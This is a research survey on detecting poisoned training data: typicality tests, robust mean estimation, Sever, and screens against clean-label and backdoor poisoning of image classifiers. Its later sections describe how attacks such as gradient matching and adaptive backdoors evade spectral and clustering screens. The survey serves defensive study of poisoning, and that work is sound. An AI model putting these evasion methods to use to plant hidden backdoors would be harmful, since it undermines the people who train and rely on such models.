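This geometry became a practical concern when researchers tried to detect unfamiliar images with generative models, which learn to produce new images like those in their training data. Many of these models also compute a density, usually called the likelihood, for any image. The obvious screen, discarding images with low likelihood, failed in some cases. Glow, a leading model of the time, gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles it had trained on. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than the clothing.

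Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that the foreign images resemble the centre of the Gaussian, with high density but outside the typical set. They noted that an all-black image had the highest density of any input tested on the clothing model, which never generated one. Their test flags images whose likelihood is too high as well as too low:

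1. Estimate the entropy by averaging the surprise of the training images.
2. Average the surprise of a new batch of M images, and take the absolute difference from the entropy.
3. Compute the same difference for 50 random batches of clean images that the model did not train on, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile.
4. Flag the new batch if its difference exceeds the threshold.

The table gives the share of foreign batches that the test flagged. It flagged at most 5% of clean batches in these settings. PixelCNN is another generative model, and ImageNet is a large, varied collection of photographs.

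| Model and training images | Foreign images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Larger batches help because averaging over M images shrinks the random variation by a factor of √M but leaves any consistent difference unchanged. The letters and the clothing in the bottom row had almost the same distribution of likelihoods, so there was no consistent difference to find. With a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 photographs came even closer to the estimated entropy than unseen faces did, so no threshold could have separated them.

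Batches of training data rarely contain only poisoned examples. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, about 78% of random batches of 25 contain no poison, and most of the others contain a single poisoned example. To remove poison, a screen has to classify individual examples.

In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) scored single images by how far their likelihood lay from the clean median in either direction. For a PixelCNN-type model trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUC for house numbers from 0.16 to 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing, but lowered it for celebrity faces from 0.88 to 0.77. For photographs of different kinds of object from a similar collection, the AUC was only 0.57. Wang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet made typicality work on single examples for data in general.

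### Disputes about the explanation

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame the models' fit. They argue that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, so a correct model would give house numbers a density of zero. A small error is enough to rank them above CIFAR-10 images. Suppose there are a million possible clean images, all equally likely, and 100 foreign ones. A model that moves 0.01% of the total probability onto the foreign images, split equally, makes each of them slightly more likely than any clean image, yet it produces a foreign image only once in 10,000 samples on average. Zhang and colleagues admit that their assumption about house numbers can't be tested.

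They also call the typical set an arbitrary choice. In the coin example, replacing one sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size and slightly higher total probability, so small size and high probability are no reason to prefer the original set. On this view, when the test of Nalisnick and colleagues works, it is because the test compensates for a known error in the models.

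Wang and colleagues found the same failure in a plain Gaussian model of pixel values, where ranking by likelihood gave an AUC of 0.02 for house numbers against CIFAR-10. The problem is not limited to deep networks. But a Gaussian describes photographs poorly, so either the typical set or a bad fit could explain this result. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) gives a more specific explanation for models like Glow. It found that they learn correlations between neighbouring pixels that are common to images of all kinds.

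In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) object to using density to detect anomalies, even when a model estimates it perfectly, because density depends on how the data are encoded. If the points of the 10,000-dimensional Gaussian are described by their distance from the centre and a set of angles, the points stay the same, but the density now peaks near distance 100 and falls to zero at the centre. Under weak conditions, a reversible re-encoding can even make the density equal everywhere. With one feature, replacing each value by its percentile does this. Every example then has exactly average surprise, so the typicality test passes everything. A defender's choice of encoding therefore helps determine which examples count as unusual.

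Researchers still use typicality in other forms despite these objections. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) describes a typicality score based on how steeply the likelihood changes around an image, and reports that it outperforms other scores on several benchmarks.

The most important result for a defender is a proof by Zhang and colleagues that no test of single examples works against every alternative distribution. For example, moving each point from a two-dimensional Gaussian onto the diagonal line, while keeping its distance from the centre, leaves the distribution of the points' densities under that Gaussian unchanged. A test based on the density of one point at a time therefore flags moved points exactly as often as clean ones. Any other pointwise score has similar blind spots, which an attacker who knows the score can exploit. Plotting a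 few dozen of the moved points together would reveal the line.

### A cluster at a normal distance

In the 10,000-dimensional Gaussian, suppose that 1% of the dataset is poison, all of it at one spot 100 units from the centre. Each poisoned example is at a typical distance from the centre, but together they shift the dataset's mean by 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is one standard deviation of a single feature. They also raise the variance in the direction of the spot from 1 to about 100.

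An attacker can make the cluster less obvious by shifting the poisoned examples a shorter distance, a, in one shared direction and letting them vary normally in every other direction. Shrinking that variation slightly keeps every poisoned example about 100 units from the centre. The table shows the effect when 1% of the dataset is poisoned.

| Common displacement a | Shift of the mean | Variance in that direction |
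|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

A defender who knew the direction could find the examples displaced by 30 units with even a pointwise test, since clean examples almost never lie more than 5 units out in a direction chosen beforehand. But every clean example lies about 100 units out in the direction of its own position, so a defender without that knowledge has to examine many examples together to find the direction that the displaced ones share. The textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* describes the key difficulty as being unable to identify outliers individually in high dimensions, even when they move the mean significantly.

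### How far hidden poison can move the mean

The table follows from a short calculation. Let ε be the poison's share of the whole dataset, which for small amounts is nearly the same as its share of the clean data. If the poison is displaced by a in a common direction, the mean shifts by

εa.

The variance in that direction rises by ε(1 − ε)a², or about

εa².

The shift grows in proportion to a, while the added variance grows with its square. Suppose a screen notices any added variance above δ. To stay hidden, the attacker needs εa² ≤ δ, so a can be at most √(δ/ε), and the shift is at most

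ε × √(δ/ε) = √(εδ).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.03. Using a different displacement for each poisoned example doesn't help the attacker, because the shift depends on the average displacement and the added variance depends on the average squared displacement. For a given average displacement, the average squared displacement is smallest when all the displacements are equal.

This limit doesn't depend on the number of features. A screen that only checks distance from the centre permits displacements of up to √d, so the mean can shift by ε√d. With ε = 0.01, that shift is 1 for 10,000 features and 10 for a million.

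The group test limits the harm even when it finds no poison. If the attacker chooses a = 3, the screen flags nothing and every poisoned example stays in the dataset, but the mean moves by only 0.03.

A defender needs a lot of data to detect a small amount of added variance, because the search has to cover every direction, and even clean data will appear stretched in some of them by chance. For n examples from a Gaussian with d features and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the largest measured variance is about (1 + √(d/n))², which is 1.21 with 10,000 features and a million examples. A threshold of 1.1 would then raise a false alarm on clean data. The defender would need roughly 4 million examples to bring the largest measured variance down to 1.1.

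### Filtering along the widest direction

Statisticians already had robust estimators of the mean for any number of dimensions, such as a generalisation of the median that John Tukey proposed. The trouble was computing them. Peter Huber, a founder of the field, complained in 1997 that the methods then on offer could not handle even a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns. In 2016, two groups of computer scientists independently found efficient algorithms for well-behaved data. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, turned one of these algorithms into usable software. Their filter repeats five steps:

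1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the current dataset.
2. Find the direction in which the data vary most, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
3. If the variance in that direction is no larger than clean data could produce, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each example lies from the mean along that direction.
5. Find a distance beyond which there are more examples than clean data would have, remove the examples beyond it, and start again.

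When the poisoned examples form a cluster at distance 100, the first pass finds the direction of that cluster. Along that direction, the clean examples lie within about 4 units of the centre and the poisoned ones lie at 100, so nearly any cutoff separates them.

When the defender knows only that the variance of the clean data is limited, the filter picks its cutoff at random, so that an example's chance of removal is proportional to its squared distance from the mean along the chosen direction. If the variance is far above the clean limit, the poison must account for most of the total squared distance, so each pass removes more poisoned examples than clean ones on average. *Lecture 17* (2025), from the University of Washington, states that one pass of the filter either certifies that the mean is close to the true one or removes more bad points than good.

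The error in the estimated mean depends on what the defender can assume about the clean data. If every feature has a known variance of 1, features are uncorrelated, and extreme values are as rare as in a Gaussian, the error is at most a constant times ε√log(1/ε). Achieving this bound takes on the order of d/ε² examples, or 100 million for d = 10,000 and ε = 1%, before counting logarithmic factors. If the defender knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the error is at most a constant times σ√ε.

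The constants matter in practice. If the clean variance is at most 1, the second version of the filter stops once the largest variance falls to 9. For ε = 1%, a bound in the University of Washington's *Lecture 5* (2025) then limits the shift to about 0.5. This bound also allows for an attacker who deletes clean examples. The limit is about sixteen times the 0.03 calculated above on the assumption that the defender knew the clean variance almost exactly.

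Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the filter on Gaussian data with 100 to 400 features and 10% outliers. Its error was almost the same as that of averaging only the clean examples. The errors of simpler methods, such as discarding obviously distant points, grew with the number of features. The researchers first had to adjust the cutoff, because a direct implementation of the theory removed no outliers in many realistic cases. Their adjusted version searches for a cutoff that discards between half and one and a half times the expected share of outliers, so it needs a good estimate of that share.

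The researchers also used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. Plotting the data along their two directions of greatest variation roughly reproduces the map of Europe, and adding a small number of outliers destroyed the resemblance. The filter largely restored it but also removed real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset came from Turkey, and the researchers consider it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers.

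*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) describes how the same ideas have since produced efficient estimators both for data with many extreme values and for protecting the privacy of the people in a dataset.

### From averages to trained models

A defender usually wants to protect a trained model instead of an average. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, reduced this problem to the earlier one. Because training stops when the examples' gradients cancel out, poison can move the model only if its gradients are large and point in a common direction, which increases the variance of the gradients in that direction. Sever works as follows:

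1. Train the model on the current dataset.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained weights and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its gradient's component in that direction, and remove the examples with the highest scores.
5. Retrain, and repeat until the variance is acceptable.

In the experiments, the researchers removed a fixed share of the examples in a fixed number of rounds. They compared Sever with pointwise scores such as distance from the average input, loss, gradient size, and distance from the average gradient. The last score uses the same gradients as Sever but does not measure whether they share a direction.

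The Sever paper tested its method on the Enron spam data, using 96 settings of the attack algorithm that Koh and colleagues had published that year. With 1% poison, Sever's worst error rate was 7.3%. The other methods had error rates between 13.4% and 20.5%, and the spam filter's error rate without poison was 3%. In a regression on drug data with 10% poison designed to fool the other methods, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the others and 1.23 without poison. Most of the pointwise screens did worse there than no screen, because they mainly discarded good data, which increased the poison's share.

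At 3% poison, Sever's worst error rate on the spam data rose to 13.5%. Six of 48 attacks caused this through a form of masking. The model classified some of the poisoned emails correctly, so their loss and gradient were zero and Sever could not detect them. After the first round had removed other poison, the retrained model misclassified these emails, which made them detectable. With a third round of removal, the error rate under all six attacks was at most 7.4%.

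These results favour the defender in some ways. Every method that removed a fixed share of the data chose that share using the true amount of poison, and the researchers added the third round after seeing two rounds fail. The attacker was also not fully adaptive. The researchers picked the settings that hurt Sever most, but the spam attack was built to pass other screens. Even so, Sever used no trusted examples and withstood attacks that, between them, got past every type of pointwise score in the comparison, though no single spam attack got past them all.

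An alternative is to filter the gradients at every step of training instead of only at the end. According to the University of Washington's notes, this is slower in practice. Sever trains the model once per round and may in theory need a number of rounds proportional to the number of weights, but it usually finishes in a few.

### What the clean data must look like

Sever's guarantee bounds the average clean gradient at the final weights by a constant times σ√ε, plus a term for imperfect training. If the loss is convex, the model is therefore close to the best one, but a neural network may still be a poor model, because the guarantee shows only that the clean loss is nearly flat at those weights.

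The guarantee also assumes that the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, for all weights that training could reach. Real data often vary far more in a few directions than in the rest, as Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge. If the clean variance is 25 in one direction and 1 in all the others, a filter with a single threshold has to allow a variance of 25 in every direction. Poison can then add 24 to the variance in any of the other directions. With 1% poison, the mean can shift by √(0.01 × 24) = 0.49 instead of 0.03.

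The defender could rescale the data so that every direction has the same variance, but this requires an estimate of the covariance matrix that the poison can't distort. The 2017 filter can provide one for Gaussian data by using fourth powers instead of squares. With d features and a poisoned fraction ε, it needs on the order of d²/ε² examples, which is 10¹² when d is 10,000 and ε is 1%.

Another condition, given in the University of Washington's *Lecture 6* (2025), is that small subsets of the clean data cannot cause a very large variance in any one direction. Text in a rare dialect or medical records of a rare disease can break this condition in the same way as a cluster of poisoned examples. The filter can't distinguish these groups from poison because it uses only a group's size and its distance from the rest of the data.

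Diakonikolas and colleagues found that Sever works best when the data has many nearly independent features that each help predict the label. Raw pixels and word counts rarely meet this condition, so the researchers suggested training a neural network to produce better features. Later researchers applied spectral tests, which look for directions of unusual variance, to the features of deep networks. With this approach, the defender has to learn the features from data that may already be poisoned.

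## Deep networks: correctly labelled poison and screens on learned features, from 2018

A deep network converts an image into a list of numbers, its learned features, and a final layer turns those features into a label. Two images that look different to a person can have almost the same features. From 2018, attackers exploited this to make poisoned images that look normal and carry the correct label. Defenders began to run their screens on learned features instead of pixels.

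### One harmless-looking photograph

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, called such examples clean-label poison. Suppose an attacker wants a network to label one particular photograph of a fish, the target t, as a dog. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a dog, b, and looks for an altered version x that keeps

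‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

small, where f(x) stands for the features of x. The first term brings the features close to those of the fish, the second keeps the pixels close to those of the dog, and β sets the balance. Anyone who checks the result finds a picture of a dog labelled "dog". In the network's features, however, the picture lies among the fish. To fit its label, training has to turn the boundary between the classes, and the target ends up on the dog side as well.

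Shafahi's group tried this on the dog and fish photographs that Steinhardt and colleagues had used in 2017. A network trained on other images supplied the features, and only its final layer was retrained. They attacked 1,099 target images separately, and each time one poisoned image among 1,801 was enough to make the network misclassify the target. Accuracy on the test images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. The group attribute the 100% success rate to the final layer having more weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so that it could always fit the poisoned one.

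This is consistent with the 2017 guarantee for these photographs, because that guarantee covers the average loss. One wrong answer among 1,099 changes the error rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

A screen on raw pixels can detect almost no difference between the poisoned images and clean ones. In one version of the attack, no pixel value changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, and the success rate was still 100%. If a typical photograph differs from its class average by about 60 levels per pixel value, a change that small alters its distance from the average by at most about 3%. Checking the labels doesn't help either, because they are correct.

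The attack is harder when the defender retrains the whole network. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a poisoned frog and a target aeroplane, retraining changed the network's early layers so that the frog's features were back among those of other frogs, while the target's stayed where they were. Shafahi and colleagues overcame this by using about 50 poisoned images made from different originals, each with a faint overlay of the target. The attack got birds classified as dogs about 60% of the time. It got aeroplanes classified as frogs 53% of the time with random targets, and 70% with the 50 aeroplanes the network had classified with the least confidence.

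### A vote among neighbours

A poisoned image of a frog that has the features of an aeroplane will be closest to images of aeroplanes when images are compared by their features. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used this to screen training data in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. For each training image, their method finds the k images with the most similar features and discards the image if its label isn't the most common one among them. If k is more than twice the number of poisoned images, they can't outnumber the clean ones among the k neighbours, so the defender needs only a high estimate of that number. If k is too large, the method also discards clean images, and the researchers recommend setting k to between one and two times the number of images in a class.

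They tested the screen on feature collisions and on convex polytope, a related attack that surrounds the target with several poisoned images instead of placing each one on top of it.

| Screen on learned features | Feature-collision poison removed | Clean images removed | Convex-polytope poison removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
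| Distance from class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |

Peri's group took the features from a network they had trained only on clean images. In the convex-polytope test, the defender had 48,000 clean images for training that network and about 500 images to screen. This is realistic for someone adapting a trusted model to a small, untrusted dataset, but not for someone whose whole dataset is untrusted. Features from a network already trained on the poison might have hidden it, since retraining moved Shafahi's single poisoned frog image back among the other frog images.

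Peri and colleagues warned that the screen relies on poisoned examples lying near the target in feature space and might fail against attacks that don't produce this pattern. Such an attack appeared the following year.

### Matching gradients instead of features

If an attacker could add the target to the training set with the wrong label, training would push the network towards mislabelling it. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) produces a similar effect with correctly labelled images. The attacker slightly alters many images so that the sum of their gradients points in the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled target. Koh and colleagues had already shown that, for linear classifiers, poison acts only through the sum of its gradients. In a deep network the gradients change throughout training, so the match is approximate, but it was close enough for the attack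 to work on networks trained from scratch.

The attack succeeded 90% of the time when the attacker altered 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images. In the same test, *MetaPoison* (2020), an earlier and much slower attack on networks trained from scratch, succeeded 43% of the time, and the feature-collision method 1%. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded in 80% of trials when the attacker altered 0.05% of more than a million images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels. These figures come from about ten targets each, and the attacker knew the network's design. In a larger benchmark with fainter changes, the attack succeeded 45% of the time on the design the attacker had prepared for and 8% on a very different one. Preparing for several designs at once raised the 8% to 35%.

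Geiping and colleagues found that the features of the poisoned images were distributed like those of clean ones. They tested an outlier filter on a class of 5,000 images, 2,000 of them poisoned. Of the 500 images the filter discarded, 248 were poisoned, whereas discarding 500 at random would have caught 200. The filter caught 12% of the poisoned images and wrongly discarded 8% of the clean ones. This was a hard test, because poison that makes up 40% of a class strongly affects what counts as normal in it. The attack needs only a quarter as much poison, and the filter might have done better against that amount.

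### Two clusters in one class

Backdoor poison leaves more evidence in the learned features for a screen to detect. In the usual backdoor attack, the attacker puts a trigger on images from one class and labels them as another, so the network has to learn the trigger to fit those labels. Two groups published screens based on this within days of each other in November 2018.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a poisoned network labels a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker the same way but for different reasons, which should show in its features. Their screen has four steps:

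1. Train a network on all the data, poison included.
2. For each class, record the features in the last hidden layer and compress them to about ten numbers per image.
3. Split the class into two clusters.
4. Decide whether one of the clusters is poison.

Step 4 is necessary because the clustering method always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, whereas poison formed a small cluster. A slower but more reliable check is to retrain without the suspect cluster and see how the new network labels it. If the network labels most of the "speed limits" as stop signs, the cluster is poison.

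On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, activation clustering sorted almost 100% of images correctly. The same clustering on raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, well below the 90% a defender would get by calling every image clean. Activation clustering also worked when a class mixed several kinds of images or when the poison came from several classes, and it separated poisoned film reviews from clean ones perfectly.

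The method assumes that poison is a distinct minority with false labels. If a cluster of poison were correctly labelled, a network retrained without it would probably predict the same labels, so the cluster would pass the screen. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), a study of backdoors in malware detectors, poisoned only 0.1% of the harmless training programs and changed no labels. Activation clustering did not separate the poisoned programs well from the rest. Subtle triggers also cause problems, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021).

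### Spectral signatures

The other screen comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. It resembles Sever, but it uses learned features instead of gradients, treats each class separately and runs only once. After training a network on all the data, the defender gives each image the score

s(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²,

where R(x) stands for the image's features, R̄ for the average features of its class, and v for the direction in which the features of that class vary most. The defender then removes the highest-scoring images from each class, 1.5 times as many as an attacker could plausibly have added, and retrains from scratch on the rest.

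Suppose poison makes up a share ε of a class, and neither the clean nor the poisoned features have a variance above σ² in any direction. Tran's group proved that the score separates the two groups, apart from a small fraction of each, if the distance between their averages satisfies

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

With σ = 1, the averages must be 11 units apart when 5% of the class is poisoned and 35 units apart when 0.5% is, because a smaller share of poison adds less variance and is therefore harder to find.

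Raw pixels don't meet the condition, because a trigger of one or a few pixels is tiny compared with the differences between whole photographs. A trained network magnifies the trigger because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. When the researchers added cars labelled as cats, the largest singular value of the features, which measures spread along the widest direction, rose from 1,017 to 1,884. Simpler scores, such as the size of the feature vector, did not cleanly separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Robust training methods such as Sever did not reliably find this poison either. They were designed to protect overall accuracy, which a backdoor leaves intact.

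The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class. Backdoor success is the share of triggered test images that receive the attacker's label.

| Poison | Number added | Backdoor success before | Poison left after screening | Backdoor success after retraining | Same test on a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes labelled as birds | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
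| Planes labelled as birds | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cars labelled as cats | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cars labelled as cats | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Horses labelled as deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The screen removed enough poison to disable the backdoor every time, but it also discarded many clean images. The defender doesn't know which class contains the poison, so the screen removes images from all ten. If the defender allows for 500 poisoned images, the screen discards 7,500, and at least 7,000 of them are clean, which is a false-positive rate of 14%.

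Correctly labelled backdoor poison is again much harder to find. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that places the features of triggered images near those of the class the attacker wants, without showing the trigger in the training data. The researchers applied the spectral screen to the class they knew was poisoned and set it to flag 135 images. It found none of the 100 poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half in the best case.

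### Rescaling the features first

The spectral screen checks only the direction of greatest variance, which may not be the direction in which the poison stands out. If clean features have a variance of 25 in one direction and 1 in the others, the screen misses poison that raises the variance in one of those other directions to 5, and it discards clean images instead.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) first rescales the features using a robust estimate of the clean covariance. This reduces the variance of 25 to 1 but leaves the variance in the poisoned direction at 5, so that direction stands out. An ordinary covariance estimate from the poisoned class would reduce the 5 to 1 as well, making the poison undetectable by its variance.

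In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) later found that SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison from each of six published attacks and only 0.2% of the clean images. The original spectral screen removed between 54% and 98% of the poison and more than 4% of the clean images. But researchers still use the original score. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), for instance, applies it to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

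### Screening after the model has learned the poison

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all take their features from a network that has trained on the poison. That network already has a backdoor by the time the screen can run, so the screen protects only the next training run. For a small image classifier, a second run takes little compute. Chen and colleagues avoided a full second run by giving the detected poison its true labels and training the existing network further on those images, which took 14 passes through them instead of 80 through the whole dataset. Error rates on data that included triggered images fell from about 33% to below 2%.

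The circularity also means that the screen catches more poison when the attack has worked well, because a weakly learned trigger leaves a weak signature. In the table from Tran and colleagues, the screen missed 57 of 250 poisoned images when the backdoor succeeded 74% of the time, 24 when it succeeded 83% of the time, and none when it succeeded 99% of the time. Missing weak backdoors matters little if they are also useless to the attacker, but an attacker can try to design a trigger that the network learns weakly from the training data and that still works reliably afterwards.

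### Removing the separation

Chen's group saw no obvious way around their screen, because the attacker doesn't control training and can't choose which features the network learns. Qi and colleagues found a way that combines two ideas and requires control over only the poisoned examples.

The first is to leave some of the triggered images with their correct labels. The trigger alone then no longer reliably predicts the attacker's class, so the network has to use the rest of the image too, which brings the features of poisoned and clean images closer together. The second is to use faint or partial triggers in the training data, varied from image to image, and the full trigger only once the model is in use. Varied triggers keep the poisoned images from forming a tight cluster, and the full trigger is strong enough to overcome the effect of the correctly labelled examples.

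The researchers tested two versions of the attack on CIFAR-10, one that blends a faint picture into the whole image and one that adds small patches. Each used 150 mislabelled images, 0.3% of the dataset, plus 150 or 300 correctly labelled ones with triggers. The table gives the share of mislabelled poison that each screen removed. SCAn, another 2021 screen, looks for separate groups within a class.

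| Screen | Ordinary blended trigger | Adaptive blended trigger | Ordinary patch | Adaptive patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% | 13.3% | 98.0% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0% | 99.1% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% | 100% | 0% |

After screening with SPECTRE and retraining, the adaptive blended backdoor still worked on 69% of triggered images and the adaptive patches on 95%, compared with 6% and 1% for the ordinary versions. Two of the four screens completely missed even the ordinary blended trigger, so some of these failures did not require an adaptive attacker.

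Without a screen, the stealthier blended attack succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89% for the ordinary blend. Adding correctly labelled images made the poison harder to find but weakened the backdoor. SPECTRE removed 67% of the poison when no such images were added and none of it when 200 were. With 200, the backdoor worked 74% of the time in an unscreened network. The adaptive patches were nearly as effective as the ordinary patch, at 97.5% compared with 99.9%.

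Both ideas were necessary, and using less poison without them did not evade detection. SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poison in an ordinary blended attack that used only 50 images. Even the adaptive attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabelled images, because the trigger was then common enough for the network to learn it strongly. The screens therefore limit how much of this poison an attacker can add, but 150 images were already enough for the attack to succeed.

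Some separation remained between the features of poisoned and clean images when the researchers used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to draw the best dividing line. A defender does not know which images are poisoned, but a better screen might detect some of the remaining difference. It is an open question whether an attacker who controls only the data can remove this difference completely.

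### When a backdoor is possible, and what filtering would achieve

Two theoretical papers examine how well any screen could work. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) proved that a backdoor attack is possible exactly when the learning problem has excess capacity, meaning that some available classifier gives the attacker's labels on inputs that never occur in clean data while staying correct on clean data. For example, if one corner pixel is black in every clean image, the weight that a linear classifier gives to this pixel makes no difference to clean images. An attacker can therefore set that weight freely by adding mislabelled images with a white corner. Deep networks can usually fit far more than their training data requires, so they seem likely to have plenty of excess capacity.

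Their second result is that, under certain assumptions, filtering and robust generalization are nearly equivalent tasks. Filtering means removing nearly all the backdoor poison from a training set, and robust generalization means learning a model that is right on new data even when someone applies the trigger. The defender must know what kinds of trigger to expect, and some classifier must give the right answer with or without them.

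A defender who has filtered the data can train on the rest while applying the possible triggers to correctly labelled examples, a form of adversarial training that teaches the model to ignore the triggers. Conversely, a defender who already has a model that ignores triggers can run it on the training set and discard the examples whose labels differ from its predictions. So a training method that made models immune to backdoors could also be used to find the poison, and filtering can't be fundamentally easier than robust learning. The equivalence doesn't mean that either task is quick. Manoj and Blum suggest that perhaps the most important open problem is to find cases in which both filtering and adversarial training are efficient.

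### A trigger that could be natural

Spurious patterns also occur in clean data. Suppose 250 of the bird photographs in a dataset have a small grey dot in one corner. An attacker may have added the dots, or the photographs may come from a camera with dust on its lens. If both histories can produce exactly the same dataset, a screen that uses only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature and detecting it is not a well-defined task.

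A person looking at the photographs might notice that the dotted "birds" are really planes, because they know what birds look like. That knowledge comes from outside the dataset. Trusted examples and clean feature extractors also bring in outside information.

Every working screen must therefore assume something, and Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions. Some assume that the trigger is small, and others that poisoned and clean images have separable features, which is not true of Qi's attacks. Their own defence assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much a network's predictions on examples with that feature change as more such examples are added to the training set, and they estimate this change from the influence of individual examples. The defence then looks for the group of examples that support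 one another most strongly.

This assumption is useful because it does not depend on what the trigger looks like or where its features lie. It is reasonable for many backdoors, because a trigger learned from a handful of poisoned images has to override everything else in a picture. But an attacker who accepts a less reliable backdoor could make the trigger weaker than some natural feature, and the defence might then discard a group of unusual but genuine images.

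### Some targets are much easier than others

A targeted attack doesn't need a trigger, and its success depends heavily on the target. Shafahi's attack worked better on aeroplanes that the network was unsure about. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this variation with the gradient-matching attack. They tried to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images of aeroplanes misclassified as each of the nine other classes, poisoning 1% of the training data and repeating every attack on eight newly trained networks.

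The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded on all eight networks, while 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time. An average over random targets is therefore a poor guide to any particular one. This also matters when testing a screen, which could lower the average by protecting the harder targets while leaving the easiest ones as exposed as before.

Xu and colleagues can predict much of this without carrying out an attack. One measure is how often a network classifies the target correctly during training, averaged over many runs. Attacks succeeded 94% of the time on images with low scores, but as little as 47% of the time on images with high scores, depending on the class the attacker chose. A second measure is how large a single step in a trained network's weights must be to make it give the target the attacker's label. A short step suggests an easy target, and the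 step size can differ for each wrong label.

They conclude that because targeted attacks leave no trace in the overall distribution of the data, defenders should find their most vulnerable inputs and give those extra protection. For example, an airport scanner could send borderline bags to a person. This moves the defender's effort from the training data to the inputs that matter, and it works only if the defender knows those inputs in advance. A company may know whose faces its door camera has to recognise, but not which emails will arrive next week. Both measures also require a network trained on clean data. The first used 100 training runs for CIFAR-10, while the second needs only the weights of a clean network, which a defender might get from someone else.

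## Unusual examples in deep networks: their influence and the cost of removing them

In linear regression, an unusual input has high leverage, and its label determines whether that leverage does harm. Deep networks have no such exact formula for influence, so researchers have had to measure it by experiment. A strange photograph may change only how the network treats a few similar photographs. The experimental results give defenders reason to hesitate before discarding unusual-looking examples.

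### Why a network should memorize rare examples

Deep networks often fit nearly all their training data, including mislabelled examples, even when they make many mistakes on new data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that fitting the training data this closely can be necessary for good accuracy, although classical theory treats it as a fault.

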